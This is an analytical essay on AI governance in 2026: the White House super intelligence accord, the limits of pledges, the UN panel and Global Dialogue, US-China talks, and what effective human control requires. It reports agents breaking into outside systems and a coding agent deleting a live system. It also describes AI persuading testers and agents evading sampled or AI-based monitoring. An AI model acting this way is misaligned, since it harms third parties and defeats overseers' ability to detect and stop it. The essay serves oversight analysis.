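OpenAI presented its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for AI. Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that each company promised:

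1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. They must also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

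The first layer covers training, so the accord applies to unreleased models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The EU's AI Act is less clear about whether it covers such models.

The accord's weakness is that it gives auditors nobody else to tell if the board committee does not act on a finding. If an auditor discovers that a company's monitors miss a third of its agents' attempts to reach the internet, the committee should order a repair, but it could decide to wait until after a product launch. The companies did not promise to publish the findings or send them to the government. Their directors also have a duty to the company, whose interests may differ from those of a stranger whose systems an agent attacks.

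Each company also picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards and accept that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

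Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no penalties. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, which Meta refused to sign even though it signed the accord. The code puts its signatories under a regulator's supervision, so Meta's choice suggests that it expects the accord to be much less demanding.

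A public promise may still have some legal effect. A company that advertised audits under the accord but never carried them out could face a claim like California's against OpenAI for misleading the public, though no court has tested this.

### Are pledges better than nothing, or better than law?

Speed is the best argument for pledges. The six companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay appeared, and METR's staff were inside Anthropic within five weeks. The EU, by contrast, could not enforce the rules behind its code of practice until more than a year after publishing the code.

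Pledges also let people experiment before anyone knows what works. Nobody had a tested design for embedded evaluation in September 2026. A law passed that month might have locked in the wrong terms for years, whereas Anthropic can widen SecureBio's access after a single review. The people who know most about a developer's systems can also set up the arrangement themselves, without explaining those systems to legislators.

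Amodei also thinks that good practices spread through competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Altman promised embedded evaluators on the same day Anthropic did, which fits this theory well. OpenAI's November agreement fits it less well, because a competitor can copy the name of a practice and leave out its most demanding parts.

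Nobody could hold Altman to his original words or stop Anthropic from rewriting its pledge to pause. Pledges are therefore weakest when keeping one would make a company lose its position, which is when people most need them. They also don't bind a developer that never signs. According to CNBC, critics compare this approach to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis.

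The companies' leaders concede much of this. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. According to The Decoder, he nonetheless called for compulsory outside testing for four risks, including loss of control, and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that month that its own blueprint for a federal framework leaves such choices to democratic processes. The companies may sincerely see pledges as a temporary measure, or they may be using them as an easy way to postpone a law. It would be hard to tell which until a serious bill came to a vote.

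### Washington's position

The federal government wants some information about advanced models but very little power over them. In June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for access to their most advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land (2026) reports that Trump delayed signing the 90-day version after industry objections, including some from his former AI adviser David Sacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order (Fortune, 2026). Neither version's pre-release access would have helped Hugging Face, because the main model in that attack was never meant for release.

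The accord continued this approach. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Federal Trade Commission, however, has opened an investigation of the leading laboratories under existing law.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Jornal do Comércio's *Trump anuncia acordo sobre autorregulação da IA com apoio de gigantes* (2026) had already reported that he was considering Clayton as an "AI czar". Trump also said he might create a ten-member safety committee, but did not say how it would operate. An intelligence chief has access to classified information about cyberattacks that private evaluators cannot see. But the accord gives Clayton no right to the auditors' reports and no power to stop a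 model, so he would need persuasion or powers from outside the accord.

Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan presented in June. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, which provides for emergency orders, followed in November.

In his second essay, also from November, Amodei asks Congress for more than the accord contains. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and rules to pace the frontier. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei considers these five elements a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Congress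 had enacted none of them by early December 2026, so a developer that removed its embedded evaluators would break a promise without violating any federal AI law.

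## Internet governance and the United Nations: multistakeholder rule-making across borders

Amodei wants frontier developers to slow down together, but some of them are in China, beyond the reach of Congress or California. People who want common rules for AI often cite the internet as a precedent. Its technical rules work in nearly every country, although most of them are not in any treaty. Engineers, companies, officials and civil society groups develop them in bodies that are open to newcomers.

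### How the internet got its rules

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that let computers exchange data. It has no formal membership, and people take part as individuals by joining a mailing list. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. As Pete Resnick explains in his 2014 guide *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, the chair has to judge whether the group has properly answered each technical objection, not how many people share it. A proposal with a hundred supporters may therefore fail if five opponents have found a flaw that nobody can answer. It may also pass with only five supporters if none of its hundred opponents has a good argument.

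A dispute in 2016 shows how this works. An IETF group was finishing TLS 1.3, a new version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The group had removed an older way of exchanging keys because it let anyone who stole a server's key read traffic recorded years earlier. In September a representative of large American financial firms asked the group to keep the old method, which the firms used to inspect traffic inside their own networks. The group refused. The firms were free to take part, like anyone else, but they had arrived more than two years into the work, and the method's convenience for them did not remove the security risk.

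The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the domain name system, which makes a web address lead to the same place everywhere. For years it did so under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. This became harder to defend after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. The next year the department offered to give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental body took its place. Companies, engineers, governments and users' groups spent two years negotiating a plan. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused to let four American states block the handover.

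These groups can now reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors. Governments mostly give advice, which the board can overrule. Brazil and Peru, for example, objected when the retailer Amazon applied to run web addresses ending in ".amazon", a name they associate with a region and its peoples. The governments' committee advised ICANN to refuse, and it did at first, but Amazon challenged the decision and won approval in 2019.

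Critics of these bodies say that open participation mainly helps those with the time and money to take part. Following one IETF standard for three years takes hundreds of hours and, for people who want to argue their case in person, several international flights. A large equipment maker can pay an engineer to do this, but a volunteer from a digital rights group in Kampala has to find the time and money herself. The discussion is also in English. The handover also left the United States with some influence. In 2020 ICANN blocked the sale of the organisation that runs ".org" addresses to a private equity firm, two weeks after California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged it to. He could put pressure on ICANN because it is a Californian charity.

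### Why the precedent may not carry over

Companies follow most of the important internet standards, even though nobody fines them for ignoring one. A simple game explains why. Two network operators each choose between format A and format B. Each cell gives the first operator's payoff, then the second's, and higher numbers are better.

| | Second operator uses A | Second operator uses B |
|---|---|---|
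| **First operator uses A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First operator uses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Once both operators use format A, one that switches to B alone can no longer connect, and its payoff falls from 3 to 0. Neither operator therefore has to be forced to keep using the standard. They may still disagree about which format to adopt. If A contains the first operator's patents, sharing it might give the first operator a payoff of 4 and the second a payoff of 2, but the second would still prefer 2 to 0.

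Now suppose two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race.

| | Second country restrains | Second country races |
|---|---|---|
| **First country restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First country races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the second country restrains its developers, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in either case, so both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

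A joint promise does not change these numbers. For restraint to last, somebody has to detect racing and penalize it, and the IETF has neither inspectors nor penalties. Racing gains a country 1 point, so if inspectors would discover a secret training run half the time, the penalty must be greater than 2 points, because the country would incur it only half the time. If they would discover one run in ten, it must be greater than 10.

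Even internet standards are self-enforcing only when a breach is visible. After the financial firms lost their argument, another standards body, ETSI, published a variant of TLS that lets a company read its own traffic, as the firms had wanted. An ordinary browser connects as usual to a server that uses this variant, so the customer is unlikely to notice that the encryption is weaker. Most AI safety measures have the same problem. If a developer skips a test for deception, its model still works just as well for customers.

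### When the second table is wrong

The payoffs in the second table are assumptions, and changing one of them can change the game. The table leaves out the possibility that the country that wins the race loses control of what it has built. Suppose a country thinks racing alone carries a 1 in 12 chance of a catastrophe, which it would score at −20. Its expected payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2 (11/12 × 4 − 1/12 × 20), less than the 3 it gets if both countries hold back.

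If the other payoffs stay the same, neither country now wants to race against a rival that is holding back, but each would still race if it expected the other to. With these numbers, a country does better by restraining its developers only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. The two countries would still need a way to check on each other, but they would not need sanctions. So leaders who take loss of control seriously should find an agreement easier to keep than leaders who think only about winning.

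The table also describes a single decision, while countries deal with each other for decades. If one of them races this year, the other can respond by racing in every later round. The country that races first gains 1 point now and loses 2 in each later round, so restraint can last if both countries think there is at least a one-third chance of another round each time. This works only if each country can tell when the other is racing. Restraint also fails if the winner of one round gains a lead that nobody can challenge, which many people in both countries hope for or fear from advanced AI.

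Racing might also be a bad strategy whatever the rival does. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that badly controlled AI is bad business. If they are right, and if this also applies to a country's most advanced systems, the country has reason to be careful even without an agreement.

Finally, many useful rules for AI don't require anyone to limit AI development. Regulators who define an "incident" differently cannot compare their figures, so they all gain from a shared definition. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion in which policy specialists noted that New York and California had coordinated their definitions for this reason. An open body like the IETF could write such definitions, or a common format for test results. Limits on training runs are closer to arms control, and require governments that can inspect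 data centres.

### Forty experts

The United Nations General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, set up the UN's two newest AI initiatives, a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a yearly Global Dialogue to discuss it. The Assembly adopted the resolution, which covers only non-military AI, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Neither initiative produces standards or limits, though the UN's telecommunications agency works on technical standards for AI.

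The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates for the panel from an open call, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. According to the Inquirer, more than 2,600 people applied, and two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the applicants. UN employees could not serve, and no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The nationality limit was in a June draft from the United Nations (2025), but a United Nations draft from July limited only the number of members with the same affiliation. The final text restored the nationality limit.

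Because of the limit, American and Chinese members hold 10% of the seats, while their countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI computing clusters. The members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two each. This is fair to other countries, which have to live with the technology too, but it doesn't give the panel any influence over the companies that own the computers.

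The panel's members serve in a personal capacity. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel therefore includes every group that multistakeholder rule-making requires, but it does not make rules, and its mandate excludes prescribing policy.

The United States opposed the panel. It had let the resolution pass in August 2025, but it asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations record, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate said her country would "not cede authority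 over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. The UN had published its criteria, but the Assembly voted on a finished list of 40, so outsiders could not easily tell why some candidates were chosen over others. Her concern about ceding authority is harder to understand, because the panel has no authority over AI.

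The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026. The panel's members first met in March, so they had about three months to prepare it. In that time they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that researchers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that nobody can guarantee scientifically that an agent will follow its instructions. The panel also found that rule-makers had not turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found that few came with any measure of whether they work in practice.

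The panel avoids recommending policies, but it comes close when it describes existing forums for AI companies, governments and scientists as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and calls a permanent platform at the United Nations one promising option. The criticism is fair, but the United Nations created the panel, so the panel is not the most neutral judge of whether the United Nations should have a larger role.

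### Two days in Geneva

When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the report, he told governments "do not wait", according to UN News. Five days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held on 6 and 7 July. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting.

Accounts of the attendance differ. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives 163 national delegations, more than 3,000 people and over 1,000 organisations from outside national governments. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives over 170 countries and 4,200 participants. The 193 were probably the countries entitled to attend, and the co-chairs' lower figures are probably the most reliable because the co-chairs ran the meeting.

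The preparations for the Dialogue were more open than those for most UN meetings. Over six months, the co-chairs received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The co-chairs also asked whether the Dialogue was needed alongside so many other forums.

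These submissions are some of the best evidence that it matters who takes part. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A meeting of governments alone would have formed a different idea of what the world wanted from AI rules. But the submissions don't show what the public thinks, because people who write to the United Nations about AI are unusual.

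eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists a two-hour session for governments on the first morning of the meeting and a one-hour session for everyone else. If the 1,000 organisations had shared that hour equally, each would have had 3.6 seconds, though some could also speak in later thematic sessions.

Guterres opened by calling for a global system of AI governance and controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, warned of a race to the bottom and asked for an independent scientific baseline. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta are right that sending a working-level speaker to a meeting with more than 60 ministers was a signal, but they overstate it by describing America as absent.

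The main product was a summary in which the co-chairs noted broad support for narrowing the gaps between countries, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders. Loss of control is not among the recurring themes that CADE lists, though one of the four main sessions was about safe and trustworthy AI and another included human oversight. Because nobody had to agree to the summary, it was probably easier to write, but it is also easier to ignore.

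The Dialogue can do little more than host discussion. Aneja and Gupta point out that the United Nations has no authority to turn that discussion into enforceable commitments. They want it to separate questions that need more debate from harms that researchers have already documented, and to press for compulsory disclosure and enforceable limits on those harms. They also suggest permanent regional forums to help set the agenda. Enforceable limits would be harder to achieve than the forums, which need only money and time, because the countries where developers are based would have to consent.

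Even the Dialogue's future is uncertain. The UN General Assembly decided to hold it every year for up to two days, and the next session is in New York in May 2027. But participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise understood its mandate to end after that session. The Assembly will review its wider agreement on digital cooperation at about the same time, and may then decide whether the Dialogue continues.

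### What outsiders got from the AI summits

Governments take turns hosting a separate series of summits, which began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Companies gained a formal role at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, where 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. The companies wrote the frameworks and chose the thresholds themselves.

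Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society groups and academics had a harder time taking part. Few civil society groups were at Bletchley. For the 2025 Paris summit, the organisers set up a steering committee and working groups that included them, but these had uneven influence, and access to the main event was restricted. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the most open. The Indian government put sessions run by civil society on the main programme and let in the public, but civil society groups could not attend on the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives.

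Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society to speak on more and more panels but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. They helped run a side event in New Delhi for over 400 people, so they know the process well but also have an interest in a larger role. Their complaint is easy to believe because the summits lack the procedures and institutions that would give outsiders influence. The summits have no secretariat, no published way of choosing the next host and no record of whether anyone kept their promises from the last summit. An academic who persuaded the Indian hosts of something in February would have to start again with the Swiss, who hold the next summit in 2027.

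More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration, which endorses multistakeholder cooperation. But its commitments are voluntary, and it includes no way to track them. These limits matter more for a promise of restraint than they would for a technical standard.

Company executives have gained more direct access to heads of government. In June 2026, France invited the leaders of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to a working lunch with G7 leaders at Évian. In July, the UN's telecommunications agency started a commission of about 44 heads of state, agency chiefs and executives. Tanner and colleagues list seven executives as members, six of whom worked for American companies.

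### Governments that want to decide among themselves

Many governments, most prominently China and Russia, have long argued that international rules should be set by states. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, 89 countries signed a revised telecommunications treaty that the United States and much of Europe rejected, partly because they feared it would give governments more control over the internet.

These governments' objections to the multistakeholder approach are partly a cover for censorship, but they also have some merit. A government can sign a treaty and enforce it at home, while a company answers to its shareholders and a campaign group to its donors. Because so many of the leading AI companies are American, giving companies seats also tends to give the United States extra influence. Brazil and Peru might reasonably see the ".amazon" case as proof of this.

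The case for government-led rule-making is strongest when the aim is restraint, since only states can inspect data centres, control exports of chips or impose sanctions. It is weaker on technical questions, where officials need to hear from engineers. Governments also do not always represent their people. A ministry that uses AI to watch journalists will not ask for limits on surveillance, so someone else has to ask for them.

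The choice between intergovernmental and multistakeholder rule-making need not be absolute. In December 2025 the General Assembly reaffirmed by consensus the role of an open forum that has followed up the UN's internet summits since the 2000s, so even sceptical governments accept some outside participation. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asks for "comprehensive international frameworks" with a fair place for its members. That wording does not exclude other participants, though the bloc's priority is clearly to secure a role for its own governments.

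China is also building its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and thought the agreement was more about appearances than commitments. President Xi Jinping presents China as a partner for developing countries. "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said that month, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

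The United States also objects to international rules, but not because it wants to replace a multistakeholder body with a treaty. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it.

### Countries that cannot test the models

An equal vote is less useful to a government that cannot judge what it is voting on. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. These countries have to rely on what the developer or another government tells them.

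Someone else's test may also miss dangers that matter locally. The panel describes errors in machine translation from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. One system translated "smallpox" as "syphilis", and another mistranslated sentence told patients that they had received intravenous insecticides when it should have said antibiotics. The panel also reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A laboratory in San Francisco could therefore test a model thoroughly in English, find it safe and miss unsafe answers that it gives to Tigrinya speakers in Asmara.

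For these countries, governments' preference for capacity conflicts less with other groups' preference for safety than the consultation suggests. A regional testing institute with staff who speak the local languages would serve both. The panel lists such institutes as possible remedies, along with temporary postings for regulators to learn the technical work and Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that such commitments need financing and measurable progress.

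Aneja and Gupta also warn about the word "capacity", because they think the UN's discussions assume that more access to AI is always good and so obscure who profits from it. A government could spend a capacity grant on subscriptions to an American or Chinese model and end up more dependent. It could judge that model better if it spent the money on five engineers to test it, though they would soon have job offers from abroad.

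### Washington and Beijing

If the danger is a race between the United States and China, the two could negotiate an agreement without the consent of 161 other delegations. In 2025, institutions in those two countries produced 94 of the 107 AI models that the UN panel's source classed as notable.

The United States and China have made a modest start. In September 2026, their officials discussed AI alongside trade, in talks that *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

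Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, explained the plan on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expects the US and Chinese governments to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and to share good practice in testing models before release and keeping humans in command. These are mostly coordination problems, because both countries gain if neither mistakes an accident for an attack.

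The latest meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour-long meeting between the two leaders, not a working session of AI officials. The next day Bessent said that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If so, they have addressed a subject that the United Nations panel and Dialogue may not discuss.

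It is not clear exactly what they agreed. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports Xi saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. "Major" could exclude many military actions, and being "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button when the system recommends it. A 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, was narrower and easier to understand, but no easier to verify.

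Nothing announced so far would change the payoffs in the second table. The two governments have described no inspections or penalties, and they still disagree about American limits on exports of AI chips. Trump gave his speech against global regulation on the same day he met Xi. The leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Even the alert channel between governments works only if developers notice incidents quickly and have to report them. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could use the channel to explain that this was an accident, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But in July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents, and during a delay like that Washington would have nothing to tell Beijing.

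The two-state approach also leaves out almost everyone else. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, attended the leaders' summits in May and September, but independent scientists and civil society groups had no comparable place. If the two governments settled on a weak testing standard, countries such as Kenya and Brazil would have to accept models that met it. Even so, the participants whom Tanner and colleagues quote doubted that the United Nations would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident.

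## What effective human control requires, and which of these arrangements provide it

Effective control requires both knowing about a problem and being able to stop it. An evaluator may see almost everything inside an AI company but be unable to stop any of it, while an official with the power to shut a system down may learn of an emergency from the news. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as requiring someone who can notice a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what it did, and who would face consequences for failing to act. This definition covers both oversight and control in the narrower sense. The paper also requires that people outside the organisation can check the evidence and that someone has used or tested the means of halting the system.

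Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in organisations adopting such reviews. Their evidence consists mainly of fifty older practices, from football referees to bank supervision, which they call "principles, not proof". One example shows why that caveat is needed. For about four centuries, a Catholic official argued against each candidate for sainthood. Pope John Paul II took away the office's power in 1983 and then canonised more saints than any pope before him. The paper concludes that output rises when nobody can say no. But a pope who wanted more saints would probably have canonised more even if the office had kept its power.

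The list is still useful, because each condition can fail while the others hold.

### Detecting a problem

Manheim and Homewood hold that every kind of oversight requires the ability to detect failures. Sometimes failures go undetected because nobody is looking for them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

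People can also check a system's results and still be misled. Suppose a police force sends patrols wherever its software predicts crime. Officers record more crime in those streets because they are there to see it, and the records then seem to confirm the prediction. Manheim and Homewood mention predictive policing as a case in which feedback masks errors, so reading the same records more carefully would not help.

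Some organisations don't know which agents they are running. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents that nobody had approved, but a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and they treat the figure as rough. They would give every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The expiry date is probably the most useful, because an agent whose owner has left the company would stop on that date even if nobody noticed it was still running.

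Outsiders can detect some problems without a company's permission. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of observable trace, including conversations that users post online, procurement records and traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. But they conclude that outsiders cannot use these traces to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that companies hold many of the most informative ones, such as internal logs.

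Access to that evidence can also come with conditions that make it less useful. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that measures under discussion in October 2026 included having laboratory employees observe evaluators at work. This would protect trade secrets, but an engineer might not mention doubts about a test in front of a manager.

### Objecting

An objection has to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on it going ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of who objected and whether the person in charge accepted, overrode or ignored the objection. A record that the organisation writes afterwards shows only that someone disagreed, possibly too late to affect the decision.

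They compare the protection an objector needs to that of workers on a Toyota production line, any of whom can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three researchers in October may have discouraged staff from objecting. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones, according to CNBC.

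An overseer may also fail to object because the AI system has persuaded her not to. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes how a system might lead a tester to draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. The tester would then see no reason to object, even though she had the information, authority and time to do so.

The hardest condition to get right is that the decision-maker has something to lose. Suppose a manager earns a $200,000 bonus if a model is released on time and suffers nothing if it later harms strangers. She has a reason to dismiss warnings, and putting her name on the decision would give her a reason to take them seriously. But if she would lose her job after any incident, she might block every doubtful release until her employer started bypassing her. A surgeon whose hospital judges him by his patients' death rate faces a similar temptation, because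 he can lower the rate by refusing the sickest patients.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge the decision by what the manager knew and whether she answered the warning in writing, rather than by the outcome. This is sensible, though they admit that a complex failure can't always be traced to one person. The opposite mistake is to give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of human control.

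### Stopping in time

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that forbids its AI models to resist correction or shutdown. Such a rule helps if the model follows it, but somebody still has to decide to shut the model down, and people with the power to intervene may not fully use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers, but it never used the strongest one, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

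Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the ability to stop a system as a mere claim until someone has used or tested it. A good test would cover both the switch and what happens after the system is off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. A hospital whose agent assigns patients to beds could turn it off for one night every three months and have the staff assign beds by hand. If they cannot, the director will not dare to shut the agent down.

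How often a supervisor stops something is a poor measure of how good control is, because a supervisor who never stops anything may be timid or may have staff who fix problems early. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a better measure is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

Some actions are easy to reverse. A bank can often undo a fraudulent payment, and an engineer can restore a deleted file from a backup. Others are harder to reverse. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Nobody can recall stolen medical records once they are online. For irreversible actions, Rosenbacke and colleagues define control more carefully: people have it only if they can prevent the action. Somebody therefore has to identify the irreversible actions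 before the agent starts.

### How much people can review

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour, and a reviewer can check 60 an hour. Checking every action would take about 167 reviewers working at once. If the agents run day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the company would need about 700 reviewers.

Most companies would check a sample instead. A random sample of 1% leaves 100 actions to check each hour, which two reviewers can manage. If they recognise 70% of the violations they see, the chance of catching any particular violation is 0.01 × 0.7, or 0.7%.

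Whether this is good enough depends on the kind of violation. If the agents commit 100 independent violations, the reviewers have about a 50% chance (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one. That may be acceptable for a minor habit such as reading files outside the task, since one catch can reveal the habit and it will probably continue long enough for someone to notice. But if a single irreversible violation can do the damage, the reviewers have a 0.7% chance of catching it.

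Several assumptions matter here:

- **Independence.** The 100 violations might all be of one kind, and there might be a 30% chance that the reviewers cannot recognise that kind at all. The chance of catching at least one then falls to about 44%. It can never rise above 70%, however many violations there are.
- **Random sampling.** An agent that can tell which actions the reviewers will check can behave well in those and break the rules in the rest.
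- **Timing.** The calculation counts a violation as caught even if the reviewer sees it an hour after the damage. To prevent harm, the action has to wait for the review.
- **Separate actions.** A reviewer who looks at one action at a time may miss a harmful pattern made up of harmless steps.

The company can make human review more effective by focusing it on irreversible actions. If only six of the 10,000 actions each hour are irreversible, one reviewer can spend ten minutes on each before it goes ahead. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) makes a similar proposal for programming: people should concentrate on decisions, which are rare, and leave the many individual changes to automated checks. For example, an engineer would decide whether an agent may alter the payment system at all, but would not read every line it edits.

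### AI systems that monitor AI systems

The same arithmetic explains why companies use AI to monitor AI. Suppose an automated monitor reads all 10,000 actions and flags 80% of violations and 1% of harmless actions. It produces about 100 alerts an hour, which two people can check. If they still recognise 70% of the violations they see, the chance of catching any given violation is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. That is 80 times the chance with random sampling, for about the same amount of human work.

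The 70% figure is the weak point. If the agents commit one violation an hour, only about one alert in 125 is real. After a week of false alarms, the reviewers will probably pay less attention, a problem Manheim and Homewood call alert fatigue. Even if the reviewers recognised only 20% of real violations, they would still have a 16% chance of catching any given one.

A monitor can share the weaknesses of the system it watches. When Anthropic repeated its experiment with an AI-run office shop, it added better oversight tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", and the shop did much better in the company's own offices. But Gardhouse and colleagues report that when the same system ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An AI supervisor adds little protection if users can persuade it as easily as they can persuade the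 agent it supervises.

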